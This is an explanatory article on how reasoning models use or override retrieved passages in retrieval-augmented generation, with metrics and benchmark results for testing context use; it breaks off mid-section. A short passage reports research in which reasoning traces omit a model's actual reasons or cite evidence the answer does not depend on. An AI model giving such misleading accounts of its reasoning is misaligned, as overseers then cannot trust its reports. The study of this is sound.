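# How reasoning models use retrieved text, and when their own reasoning overrides it

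## What it means for a model to use or override retrieved text

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a language model in which a separate program first looks up relevant text and puts it in the model's prompt. In its simplest form, a user asks a question, a retriever searches a collection of documents for the passages that best match it, the software places those passages in the prompt next to the question, and the model writes an answer. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIR³AG*, reduce the process to two lines, given here with words in place of most symbols:

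*passages = Retriever(question, collection)*

*answer = Model(question, passages; Θ)*

The Θ stands for the model's parametric knowledge, which is what it can state from its trained weights without the passages. The context is the text in the prompt, here mainly the passages. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) distinguishes parametric knowledge, which a model acquires during pre-training, from contextual information, which it receives only when someone asks it something. Larger systems add a step between the two lines to remove duplicates, re-rank the passages and try to resolve contradictions among them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this step integration in *Towards Agentic RAG with Deep Reasoning*.

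People use RAG because a model's parametric knowledge ends at some date, is thin on specialised subjects, and usually contains nothing about a company's internal documents. *Synergizing RAG and Reasoning* (Gao, Bi and colleagues, 2025) lists freshness, domain coverage and factual accuracy as the gaps that retrieval fills. Retrieval also lets readers check an answer against its source, but only if the model actually used the retrieved passage to produce the answer.

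### What a reasoning model adds

A reasoning model is trained to write out a long series of steps, called the reasoning trace, before it answers. An ordinary language model can also write out steps, but Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) observe in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* that it typically follows one approach to the end and does not go back if it fails. A reasoning model tries several approaches, checks them and then summarises the best. OpenAI's o1 was the first prominent example. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was the first highly capable reasoning model whose traces outsiders could read.

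One way to produce such a model is reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the recipe. The company started from a raw pretrained model and gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program can check. For each problem the model produced 16 attempts. An attempt earned one reward for a correct final answer and another for the right format, with the working inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another. The training algorithm then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

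*advantage = (reward of this attempt − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group*

Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* describes the accuracy reward as 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. Considering only this reward, if 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training pushes the model towards whatever the four correct attempts had in common. The traces grew longer during training, although nobody asked for longer ones.

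For these problems, the reward did not depend on the content of the working, so a trace that used a supplied document would have scored the same as one that ignored it, provided both reached the right answer. DeepSeek-R1 itself went through further stages, including fine-tuning on written examples and a second round of reinforcement learning with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. Still, Chen and colleagues note that developers often train reasoning models this way without optimising them for RAG.

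Developers can also produce a reasoning model with less compute through distillation, in which they train a smaller model to imitate many worked solutions written by a large reasoning model. DeepSeek released several small models trained this way, and experiments on retrieval often use them because they take little compute to run.

In a RAG system, the prompt contains the question and the retrieved passages, and the model writes a reasoning trace before its answer. It generates each word from all the text before it, so the answer depends on the passages directly and also on how the trace interprets them. If the model misreads a passage or leaves it out of the trace, the answer follows a long stretch of text that doesn't reflect what the passage says. An ordinary model that answers immediately has no trace between the passages and its answer.

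### Which model is the "base model"?

Papers in this area often compare a reasoning model with its "base model", a phrase with at least three meanings. *DeepSeek-R1* uses it for the raw pretrained network, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and calls the instruction-following version, DeepSeek-V3, the "instructed" model. *To Trust or Not to Trust?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses "base LLM" for whatever model a question-answering system is built on. In the debate over reasoning and retrieval, the phrase usually means the instruction-tuned model of the same family, which a customer would otherwise deploy. "Ordinary counterpart" is a less ambiguous name for that model, and the term also covers a reasoning model with its thinking switched off.

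Instruction tuning changes how much a model gains from retrieved passages. In *ESGenius* (2025), a benchmark on sustainability topics, retrieval improved the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B by 25.24% and the standard version by 14.20%. Comparing a reasoning model with a raw pretrained one therefore measures the combined effect of instruction tuning and reasoning training.

Even the right non-reasoning counterpart to a reasoning model is often not the model it was trained from. DeepSeek, for example, trained both R1 and V3 from V3-Base. Distilled models can differ even more from their counterparts. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (Wu, Sachan and colleagues, 2026) pairs Qwen2.5-7B with a DeepSeek distillation that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a variant specialised for mathematics. A gap between the two could come from the reasoning training or from the mathematical specialisation,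 and the comparison alone can't separate these effects.

Some newer models allow a cleaner comparison. In Qwen3, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, a short tag in the prompt turns thinking off, so the same weights can answer with or without a reasoning trace. Comparing the two modes isolates the effect of writing a trace but not the effect of reasoning training, because both modes use weights that have had that training.

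### One question, four cases

Whether a model should follow a passage depends on what the model knows and what the passage contains. *IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026) sorts questions by these two factors. One of its questions is, in essence, who coached the Mississippi State women's soccer team to 62 wins, 35 losses and 18 draws between 2019 and 2024. The answer is James Armstrong. Here, a model "knows" this if it answers correctly with no passages in the prompt.

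| The model alone | The passages | Name in *IRB* | If the model ignores the passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows | Right | Redundant | The answer stays correct, but the passages had no part in it |
| Knows | Wrong | Resilience | Good judgement: the answer stays correct |
| Does not know | Right | Augmentation | A fault: the evidence was there and the answer is wrong |
| Does not know | Wrong | Hopeless | No gain; the best reply is usually "I don't know" |

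Suppose the model knows that Armstrong holds the record, and the retriever returns a team page that names Armstrong. This is the Redundant case, and we can't tell from accuracy whether the model used the page. If the page instead credits the record to another coach, the user would want the model to set it aside, since repeating it would turn a correct answer into an incorrect one.

The faults that matter most for RAG are in the Augmentation case, where the model on its own would give the wrong coach or no answer, but the retrieved page correctly names Armstrong. If the model still names somebody else, the retrieval was wasted. Hopeless questions matter less, though a model that repeats a false page may do more damage than one that declines to answer, because the page gives the error some authority.

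"Wrong" retrieved text can mean two different things. Do and colleagues count retrieval as correct only when the top five documents include every gold passage, meaning every passage known to contain evidence for the answer. If any gold passage is missing, they count the retrieval as incorrect, even if the five documents include something useful. That probably explains why the models they tested still answered 40% to 54% of the "Hopeless" questions correctly. Huang and colleagues pair each question with a context that contains either the right answer or a wrong one, so their wrong contexts are actively misleading.

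Their set-up also limits the accuracy that good judgement can achieve. A model could in principle answer every question when the context is correct, but with misleading contexts it can do no better than its closed-book accuracy, the share of questions it gets right with no passages, because a misleading text does not supply the missing fact. A model that knows 40% of the answers can therefore score at most 40% on misleading contexts and 70% on an even mix of correct and misleading ones.

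When a model's weights and a retrieved page disagree, the prompt doesn't indicate which is right. If the weights favour Armstrong, the correct answer, and the page names a different coach, the model should keep its own answer. If the weights favour the other coach and the page names Armstrong, the model should follow the page. A rule of always following the page therefore fails in the first case, and a rule of always trusting memory fails in the second. Huang and colleagues argue for a policy they call situated faithfulness, in which the model weighs its confidence in its own answer against the reliability of the text.

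Such a disagreement between the retrieved text and the model's parametric knowledge is called a knowledge conflict. The term also covers passages that contradict each other and models whose own knowledge is inconsistent, so that they answer differently when a question is reworded. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes the first kind from these two by calling it a context-memory conflict. Facts that change over time, or that people dispute, can produce several kinds of conflict at once. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that a passage is also least likely to change a model's answer about such facts. This is a problem because changing facts are a main reason for using retrieval.

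A model overrides retrieved text when it answers from its own knowledge or reasoning and contradicts or ignores relevant context. This counts as an override whether the page it sets aside names the right coach or the wrong one, so the term doesn't imply that the model was right or wrong.

The task can determine whether a model should use or override retrieved text. If a lawyer pastes in a contract and asks what notice period it specifies, the correct answer is whatever the contract says, even if a different period is more usual. If the lawyer asks what the law requires, and the pasted text is a mistaken blog post, the model should rely on what it knows. *Task Matters* (2025) tested both kinds of task and concluded that the same text can help or harm depending on which source the task is meant to draw on. Anyone counting overrides therefore needs to state what the model was supposed to do.

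### Correct, grounded, and truthfully reported

An answer is correct if it matches the facts, and grounded if the context supports its statements, whether or not they are true. Do and colleagues apply a strict test for grounding when they build their benchmark. The document must fully and explicitly support the fact, and the checker may not infer anything beyond what the document states.

An answer can easily have one property without the other. If the page names the wrong coach and the model repeats it, the answer is grounded but incorrect. If the page covers only the team's stadium and the model answers "James Armstrong" from memory, the answer is correct but ungrounded. The second result is fine for a trivia question, but it may be unacceptable for a hospital that wants every statement traceable to its own guidelines.

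An answer can also be correct and grounded when the passage had no effect on it, as in the Redundant case, where the model would have given the same answer without the passage. Do and colleagues point out that this is a standing problem for benchmarks, because newer models have often memorised the older test questions. Neither a correctness score nor a grounding score is therefore enough on its own to measure context utilisation, which is how far the supplied text changes and supports the model's answer.

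Reading a model's trace does not establish what produced its answer. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label a Qwen3 model's traces according to whether the reasoning rested directly on the passages or brought in the model's own knowledge to check them and fill gaps. These labels describe only what the traces contain, and Chen and colleagues themselves cite research in which traces sometimes omitted the model's actual reasons. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026) describes a related pattern, in which a model cites evidence that looks relevant while carrying out a generic solution that does not depend on it. A separate literature examines whether traces accurately report how models reach their answers.

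### The claim, strong and weak

The suspicion that reasoning models waste their retrieved context comes in two strengths, and people often slide from one to the other.

The weak form of the claim is that reasoning models gain less from ordinary retrieved passages than their non-reasoning counterparts do. Wu and colleagues report this pattern for general web documents on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and programming problems. Retrieval gain here means accuracy with passages minus closed-book accuracy.

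The strong form of the claim is that reasoning training reduces a model's ability to use context. If that is true, the model would be worse at using even a passage that contains exactly the information it lacks.

The weak form can be true when the strong form is false. Suppose a reasoning model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly without passages and its counterpart answers 50. Given the same passages, each model corrects three-fifths of its mistakes and still gets right every question it had right before. They used the passages equally well, but the reasoning model gains only 12 correct answers while the counterpart gains 30, because the reasoning model had fewer mistakes to correct.

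A model can also gain more than its counterpart while making worse use of the retrieved text. For example, a distilled model with patchy factual recall might answer only 30 questions correctly unaided and then correct half of its 70 mistakes after retrieval. It would gain 35 correct answers, compared with the counterpart's gain of 30.

Early evidence gives some reason to doubt that the strong form holds as a general rule. Wu and colleagues found that reasoning models also improved, on average, when the inserted text was written to suit each problem, and Marjanović and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 usually favors the context over its own knowledge when the two disagree. Do and colleagues found reasoning models more reliable than ordinary ones when retrieval had failed, which suggests that some of their overrides are useful. But results from one model, or an average over a benchmark, could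 easily hide a real deficit on questions where the model doesn't know the answer and the passage is right.

If the strong form holds, the reasoning model is unsuitable for a RAG system or needs retraining. If only the weak form holds, the model may be processing retrieved text well, and the operator's money is better spent on finding passages that contain information the model lacks.

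## How to test whether a model uses its passages

Testing the weak form of the claim requires running each model twice, once with passages and once without. The strong form requires more runs and a comparison model that matches the reasoning model as closely as possible in everything except the reasoning.

### Setting up the comparison

The tester first chooses a matched pair. The cleanest choice is one model with its thinking switched on and off. Another is two models of the same family and size, only one of which had reasoning training. Only the second pair includes the effect of that training, so both pairs are worth testing if the budget allows.

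How to turn thinking off depends on the model. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) used a parameter for Qwen3, a thinking budget of zero for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, and the "minimal" effort setting for GPT-5. At that setting, GPT-5 produces few or no reasoning tokens (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write).

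Turning thinking off also doesn't reliably stop a model from writing out its reasoning. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) compared six models and found that turning thinking off mostly suppressed visible reasoning on true-or-false questions, had very uneven effects on multiple-choice questions, and worked less well as the range of possible answers widened. Even with thinking off, an instruction to think step by step often brought the visible reasoning back. RAG prompts often contain such an instruction, so the tester should delete it and read a sample of the outputs to check for remaining reasoning.

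The next step is to measure closed-book accuracy by giving the model the same questions and instructions without the passages. It helps to record each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, because models differ a lot in how often they decline to answer. In the thinking-off runs of *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined more than 58% of questions, and GPT-5 at minimal effort declined 75% of those in FRAMES, a benchmark of multi-step questions. Passages also change how often a model declines. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, report that Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without passages and only 18.6% with them. If the tester counts each refusal as ignorance, part of the measured gain from retrieval comes only from the model declining less often. A second closed-book run,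 with instructions to give a best guess, shows how large that part is.

Each model then answers the same questions with four kinds of passage:

- gold passages, which contain the evidence
- conflicting passages, which support a different answer from the model's own
- irrelevant passages
- whatever the real retriever returns

In *CUB*, Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025) made conflicting passages for one dataset by replacing the answer in the original text with a different one. They took their irrelevant passages from the same Wikipedia page as the gold passage, so these are easy to mistake for relevant ones.

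Testers often leave out the control with irrelevant passages, but it can change the conclusion. *Evaluating Compressed Memory* (2026) used 11,313 trivia questions to test a system that feeds a model compressed versions of its passages. The model scored 5.40 points higher with passages from other questions than with no passage, and another 5.10 points higher with the question's own passage. So about half of the 10.50-point gain did not require the right passage. The share could well be smaller for a model that reads plain text, but testers would need this control to measure it.

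Everything else should stay fixed, including the order of the passages. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4o and o3-mini did best with the most relevant document first, while the other models they compared did better with it last, next to the question. The two models being tested should also have the same token limit, large enough for a full trace plus an answer. The tester should log the length of every trace, because equal limits don't guarantee equal amounts of reasoning. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), adding long extra input to mathematics problems cut Qwen3.5-27B's average trace from 8,003 tokens to 3,762, while its answers with thinking off shrank by only 19%.

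Finally, each question needs several samples, because models give different answers on different runs. Suppose a model gets some questions right half the time, with or without passages. If we compare one closed-book run with one run with passages, a quarter of these questions will look rescued and another quarter will look harmed. The measured rescue and harm rates will both be 50%, although the passages did nothing. A simple check is to run the closed-book condition twice and treat the second run as if it had passages, since any "rescues" or "harms" are then noise.

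### Why raw gains mislead

Let *a* be closed-book accuracy, *r* the rescue rate and *h* the harm rate. With passages, the model keeps a share 1 − *h* of the answers it had right and repairs a share *r* of those it had wrong:

*accuracy with passages = a(1 − h) + r(1 − a)*

Subtracting the closed-book accuracy *a* leaves the gain:

*gain = r(1 − a) − ha*

In an invented example with 200 questions, two models both have a rescue rate of 25% and a harm rate of 10%, so they use their passages equally well.

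| | Ordinary model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Right closed-book | 80 (40%) | 140 (70%) |
| Wrong closed-book | 120 | 60 |
| Rescued (25% of the wrong) | 30 | 15 |
| Harmed (10% of the right) | 8 | 14 |
| Right with passages | 102 (51%) | 141 (70.5%) |
| Gain | 11 points | 0.5 points |

The ordinary model gains 22 times as much only because its closed-book accuracy is lower. At these rates, each extra point of closed-book accuracy lowers the gain by *r* + *h*, or 0.35 points. The gain reaches zero when *a* = *r* / (*r* + *h*), which is about 71%, and any model that starts higher loses accuracy from retrieval.

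Published gains fit the formula. *RARE* (2026) defines gain in the same way and reports averages from 7.12 to 33.40 points across subject areas, with the largest gains where the model knew least. On the single-step questions that Do and colleagues wrote, retrieval raised GPT-4.1's score from 28.3% to 82.5% and that of the reasoning model GPT-5 from 39.4% to 83.5%, so GPT-5, which started higher, gained about ten points less.

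Retrieval can also raise the average score while making many answers worse. *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (2026) found positive average gains on all three of its datasets, but retrieval made the answer worse on more than 30% of the questions in HotpotQA, a multi-step benchmark. Some of those losses may be slight, because the paper scores answer quality on a graded scale. *Retrieval as a Decision* (2025) scores each question +1 if retrieval turned a wrong answer right, −1 if it turned a right answer wrong, and 0 otherwise. Dividing the number of +1s by the number of closed-book errors gives *r*, and dividing the number of −1s by the number of closed-book successes gives *h*. For Llama-3.1 on PopQA, the questions where the model was uncertain and retrieval turned a right answer wrong made up about 20% of the whole dataset, while those where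 it was uncertain and retrieval turned a wrong answer right made up 9.8%.

Rescue and harm rates also have a weakness: they are calculated on different questions for each model. The 60 questions that the reasoning model gets wrong are probably harder than the 120 that the ordinary model gets wrong, so the reasoning model's rescue rate could be lower even if it uses the passages just as well. I expect this to matter most when the closed-book scores are far apart. Comparing rescue rates only on questions that both models get wrong closed-book, and harm rates only on questions that both get right, solves this problem.

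That fix uses up questions quickly. Even without it, the reasoning model's rescue rate in the example is based on 60 questions, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 11 points. Narrowing the margin to 5 points takes about 290 closed-book errors, or nearly 1,000 questions for a model that is right 70% of the time.

### Swapping the passage

A direct test of use is to change the passage and see whether the answer changes. If the page about the Mississippi State coach names James Armstrong in one run and somebody else in the next, a model that relies on the page should change its answer accordingly. The simplest score is:

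*follow rate = answers that match the altered passage / questions asked*

According to the survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026), retrieval deserves credit for a correct answer only if the model gets the question wrong when the evidence is missing, and only if the evidence is what changed its answer. Closed-book and gold runs establish only the first point. A citation does not establish the second, because a model can attach a source to an answer that came from its training.

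The test can overestimate or underestimate how much a model uses its passages. Answers also change by chance, or because any added text disturbs the model, so the tester should subtract the rate of change under resampling and under irrelevant passages. A model that recognises a false passage and rejects it gets the same low score as one that ignores the passage entirely. If a model rarely follows conflicting passages, the tester should therefore check how well it uses gold passages on questions it can't answer from memory. If it does well there, it can use retrieved text, and it rejected the conflicting passages in favour of what it already knew.

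### Measuring how far the evidence moves the model

Evidence can make a model much less sure of its answer without changing it. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a score that registers such shifts. They ask a model whether a claim is true, with and without a piece of evidence, and read off the probabilities it assigns to "True", "False" and "None". For each of the three answers they compute a change, scaled by how much room there was to move:

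*if the probability rose: change = (after − before) / (1 − before)*

*if it fell: change = (after − before) / before*

The accumulated context usage (ACU) score is then the average over the three answers, after reversing the sign for those that the evidence should make less likely:

*ACU = (1/3) × sum of (desired direction × change)*

The desired direction is +1 for the answer that the evidence supports and −1 for the other two answers. The score runs from −1 to 1.

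For example, a model might assess a claim that the evidence refutes. Before seeing the evidence, it assigns probabilities of 0.6 to True, 0.3 to False and 0.1 to None. Afterwards, it assigns 0.15, 0.8 and 0.05. False gained 0.5 out of a possible 0.7, which is a proportion of 0.71. True lost 0.75 of its original probability, and None lost 0.5 of its own. The ACU is the average of these three proportions, (0.71 + 0.75 + 0.5) / 3, or about 0.65. A negative ACU means that the model moved away from what the evidence indicates, which Hagström and colleagues call context-repulsion.

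The scaling makes models with different starting beliefs comparable, but it exaggerates small changes near 0 or 1. A rise from 0.99 to 0.995 counts as a change of 0.5. The score also needs a short list of possible answers and access to probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. A reasoning model has usually settled on an answer by the end of its trace and gives it a probability close to 1, so the tester would have to sample many traces and use the share that end in each answer instead.

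### Invented passages against real ones

Hagström and colleagues developed the score to check whether results from artificial passages hold for real ones, a question that affects most of this research. Experimenters like artificial passages because they can control exactly what each one states. In CounterFact, a popular dataset, the passages are filled-in templates, such as a one-line statement that Geoffrey Hinton works for the BBC. ConflictQA uses longer passages, many of them written by a language model.

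For comparison, the team built DRUID, a dataset of 5,490 claim-evidence pairs. The 1,329 claims come from seven fact-checking sources. For each claim, the team collected a summary from the original fact-check and the best-ranked chunks of pages found through Google and Bing searches. Two people labelled every piece of evidence for relevance and for whether it supports or refutes the claim.

Half of the evidence that the search returned had no clear stance or was insufficient to settle the claim, and the artificial datasets leave out such evidence. Passages also conflicted with the model's own beliefs less often. For Llama 3.1 8B, the conflict rate was 97.41% for supporting passages in CounterFact, 71.16% for refuting passages in ConflictQA, and 58.09% for supporting passages in DRUID.

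The models also behaved differently across the datasets. On the artificial ones, both Llama and an older model, Pythia 6.9B, followed supporting passages much more than refuting ones, and refuting passages often moved them away from the passage's position. This was rare on DRUID, though supporting passages also moved the models less. The team suspects that the artificial text was partly responsible, because CounterFact's odd statements confuse models and a relative of the tested Llama wrote the ConflictQA claims.

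On DRUID, no single feature of a passage predicted its effect on the model. Similarity between claim and evidence mattered on ConflictQA but had little effect with DRUID's real text. Llama was somewhat less likely to follow refuting passages when they were long. Both models were more likely to follow refuting passages from fact-checking sites, perhaps because these passages address the claim directly and assertively.

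Neither model is a reasoning model, and checking claims is only one use of RAG, so DRUID doesn't show whether reasoning models ignore evidence. But it does give good reason to doubt any override rate measured only on invented passages. Such passages can show how a model responds to a conflict, but testers need passages from a deployed system's own retriever to learn how often conflicts will occur there.

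### Checking the answer against the text

Swapped passages and ACU work best when answers are short. For a summary or a long explanation, the usual approach is to check whether the text supports what the model wrote. The tester, or a language model, splits the answer into separate statements. An entailment model, which takes a passage and a statement and predicts whether the one supports the other, then checks each statement:

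*grounding score = supported statements / all statements*

This measures grounding but doesn't show whether the passage influenced the answer. A model that copies out the whole passage scores 100%. A true statement counts as a failure if the passage doesn't contain it, and Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues criticise existing methods for labelling such statements as hallucinations (*Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*). Splitting can also go wrong when a statement depends on the sentence before it, or when its support is spread over two passages.

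Instead of a general entailment model, the tester can use a detector that somebody trained specifically to find unsupported statements, or ask a large language model to act as judge. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, compared these options against human labels. Vectara, a company that sells RAG systems, employed several of the team and runs a public leaderboard based on its own detector, HHEM. The hardest of their four test sets, FaithBench, has 75 articles with ten summaries each, all by different models. They report balanced accuracy:

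*balanced accuracy = (share of bad summaries caught + share of good summaries passed) / 2*

When it judged whole summaries, the detector HHEM scored 52.6% on FaithBench, where guessing gives 50%. The comparison is a little unfair because FaithBench used HHEM, among other detectors, to pick articles on which the detectors disagreed. The best general-purpose judge, OpenAI's o3-mini with high reasoning effort, scored 68.8%. Checking claim by claim gave no consistent advantage over judging the whole summary.

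Tamber and colleagues' FaithJudge method gives the judge other models' summaries of the same article, with the errors that human annotators marked in them. With nine such examples, o3-mini's balanced accuracy as the judge on FaithBench rose to 84.0%. The examples seem to help the judge spot the errors that summaries of a given article tend to contain. In one case, FaithJudge flagged a summary that called a chemical "carcinogenic" where the source had "reportedly carcinogenic".

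FaithJudge's accuracy of 84% still leaves a lot of error when comparing two models. It caught 322 of 396 bad summaries (81%) and passed 176 of 203 good ones (87%). With those error rates, it would report a hallucination rate of about 20% for a model that hallucinates in 10% of its summaries, and about 27% for one that does so in 20%, so a true gap of 10 points would shrink to about 7. If it also misses more hallucinations in one model's style of writing than in another's, it could show a gap where there is none. This is a realistic worry, since FaithJudge under-reported hallucinations most clearly for Command-R, Mistral and Qwen models.

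FaithJudge often misses additions that a model makes from its own knowledge. FaithBench's annotators used the label "Benign" for content that is missing from the article but supported by world knowledge, and FaithJudge rated 50 of 84 summaries with this label as consistent. It would therefore probably undercount how often a reasoning model adds content from memory.

The method also needs human-annotated answers to the same source, which few testers will have for their own documents. On the public leaderboard, Tamber and colleagues report hallucination rates of 9.78% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-0528, 11.94% for GPT-4.1 and 12.52% for o3-mini. These models aren't matched pairs, but their rates don't suggest that reasoning models are generally worse at staying grounded in their sources.

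### Did the passages contain enough to answer?

When a model given retrieved passages answers wrongly, either the retriever failed to supply the evidence or the model failed to use it. Joren and colleagues separate the two by labelling whether each context is sufficient, meaning that the information in it allows a plausible answer to the question. The labeller doesn't need to know the correct answer, so the method also works on live traffic.

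Suppose someone asks which country Ali lives in, and the passage places Ali in Paris. The context is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the passage adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, the context becomes sufficient. The facts can be spread across the context, but the labeller may not add a connection between them that the context lacks.

Several automatic labellers were tested on 115 deliberately difficult examples with human labels. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with the human label 93% of the time. Searching the context for the correct answer's wording was right 81% of the time, which is decent for such a crude method, but it requires knowing the answer.

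With the labels, the tester can calculate the rescue rate for sufficient contexts only:

*rescue rate with sufficient context = wrong closed-book, right with passages / wrong closed-book, all with sufficient context*

This comparison is the closest thing to a direct test of the strong form of the claim. If a reasoning model trails its non-reasoning counterpart when the context is sufficient, on questions that both get wrong without the passages, it is failing to use evidence it was given. If the gap appears only when the context is insufficient, the problem lies with the retriever or with how the model guesses.

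A context labeled sufficient can still support a wrong answer, because the definition requires only a plausible answer. A model that overrides such a context may be right, so the tester should also check that the context supports the correct answer.

Insufficient context can still help a model answer correctly. Leading models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly with insufficient context. Joren and colleagues think the models already knew most of these answers, but they also attribute some to lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, passages that supplied one missing link in a chain of reasoning, and passages that clarified an ambiguous question. Some correct answers remained after they removed every question that the model could answer closed-book.

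### Retrieval-robustness rates

An operator may care less about why a model fails than about whether retrieval will make its answers worse. Cao and colleagues defined three rates to measure this and tested 11 models on 1,500 questions, with 5 to 100 Wikipedia documents in three orders.

The no-degradation rate is the share of trials in which the answer with documents is at least as good as the closed-book answer:

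*NDR = trials where score with documents ≥ closed-book score / all trials*

Retrieval-size robustness is the share of trials in which adding documents leaves the answer at least as good as it was with every smaller number of documents:

*RSR = trials where score ≥ score at every smaller size / all trials beyond the smallest size*

Retrieval-order robustness measures how little the score varies when the same documents appear in a different order:

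*ROR = average of (1 − 2 × standard deviation of the score across orders)*

All 11 models scored above 80% on each rate, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%. These results are better than earlier work with artificial noise had suggested. GPT-4o and o3-mini were almost level in both robustness and accuracy, even though only o3-mini is a reasoning model.

The no-degradation rate has the same bias as raw gain. If answers are either right or wrong, it equals 1 − *ha*, so at the same harm rate, a model with higher closed-book accuracy scores lower. In the invented example, both models have a harm rate of 10%, but the ordinary model scores 96% and the reasoning model 93%. Cao and colleagues found that some larger models scored lower than smaller ones, and they attribute this to the larger models' higher closed-book accuracy. The harm rate is therefore fairer for comparing models.

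All three rates also give a perfect score to a model that ignores the documents, and to one that is always wrong. Order robustness penalizes inconsistency heavily. If a model is right under one of the three orders and wrong under the other two, that question scores only about 0.06.

Reading the rates together with accuracy, though, shows losses that an average hides. Mistral Large scored higher than o3-mini without documents, but with them it scored below both o3-mini and its own closed-book result. It lost correct answers on about 14% of the questions. Its accuracy would have been 12 points higher if it had kept its closed-book answer wherever that was better.

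### Splitting results by knowledge and retrieval

A table by Do and colleagues combines several of these ideas in four cases: Redundant, Resilience, Augmentation and Hopeless. Their program creates fresh questions from recent Wikipedia articles. It takes sentences with citations, turns the facts into a small graph, hides one item and writes a question about it. Producing 1,838 questions cost about $18. Human reviewers passed 94.5% of a sample of 200, and 1,000 questions went into the test.

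The table gives the percentage of correct answers in each case, leaving out questions with a deliberately false premise.

| Model | Reasoning model? | Redundant | Resilience | Augmentation | Hopeless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | No | 96.4 | 76.9 | 87.0 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 97.4 | 68.9 | 87.7 | 52.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout | No | 88.5 | 77.8 | 82.3 | 40.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 93.7 | 68.2 | 82.7 | 41.9 |
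| GPT-5 mini | Yes | 94.8 | 88.2 | 88.2 | 51.5 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 96.9 | 87.9 | 84.4 | 53.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Yes | 94.7 | 90.0 | 86.7 | 54.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 96.3 | 82.1 | 87.0 | 45.2 |

The Augmentation column shows the rescue rate when retrieval found all the evidence. Reasoning models score between 84% and 88% and ordinary models between 82% and 88%, so these questions don't support the strong form of the claim. In the Resilience column, which covers cases where the model knew the answer and retrieval failed, every reasoning model scores higher than every ordinary one.

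I'd put more weight on the Augmentation result than on the Resilience one. GPT-4.1 mini knew only about 87 of the 800 valid questions, and those are split between two columns, so its Resilience score may be based on a few dozen questions from a single run. The paired models are also not closely matched, since GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 differ in much more than reasoning. All the answers are short facts, so the results don't cover long answers.

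A four-way split also works only if the closed-book run measures what the model knows. On the false-premise questions, where the correct response was to point out the false premise, DeepSeek-R1 scored 39.5% without passages and 22.8% with them. Do and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 tended to call any question a false-premise question, so much of the higher score came from this habit rather than from knowledge. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that retrieval destroyed knowledge.

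### Which measure answers which question

| What the tester wants to know | Measure | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Will retrieval improve this model on these questions? | Retrieval gain with the real retriever | Says little about skill, since a model that knows more gains less |
| Does the reasoning model waste evidence that it needs? | Rescue rate with sufficient context, on questions both models get wrong alone | Few such questions remain when the models know a lot |
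| How often does retrieval spoil a correct answer? | Harm rate, on questions both models get right alone | Chance changes between runs look like harm |
| Did the content of the passage change the answer? | Answer change across gold, conflicting and irrelevant passages | Rejecting a false passage looks the same as ignoring it |
| Did the evidence shift the model even if its answer stayed the same? | ACU score | Needs probabilities, and exaggerates shifts near 0 and 1 |
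| Does the text support each statement in a long answer? | Sentence-by-sentence entailment | Copying scores perfectly and true additions count as errors |
| Which of two models adds more unsupported content? | FaithJudge, or another judge with known error rates | Often passes true additions from memory, and needs annotated answers |
| Is the retriever or the model at fault? | Sufficient-context labels | A sufficient context can be wrong, and an insufficient one can help |
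| Can the operator safely add or reorder documents? | Retrieval-size and retrieval-order robustness | A model that ignores every document scores perfectly |
| When the model ignores its passages, is it right to? | Four-way split by knowledge and retrieval success | Some cells hold very few questions |

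## Does retrieval help reasoning models less?

General web passages seem to help reasoning models less than ordinary models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and coding, and they often harm performance. On factual questions that require several documents, the closest matched comparison shows no difference. Most of the evidence that reasoning models benefit less comes from a pilot study by Wu and colleagues, so the conclusion depends heavily on that study's design.

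### The pilot study

The builders of CompactDS, a web-scale collection of general text, had reported that its passages improved instruction-tuned models on hard reasoning benchmarks. They had not tried reasoning models. Wu and colleagues repeated the procedure with three pairs: Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each against a DeepSeek-R1 distillation, and Qwen2.5-32B against Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B. (The Qwen2.5-7B pair has the flaw described earlier, since its distillation started from a mathematics model.)

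They used three benchmarks:

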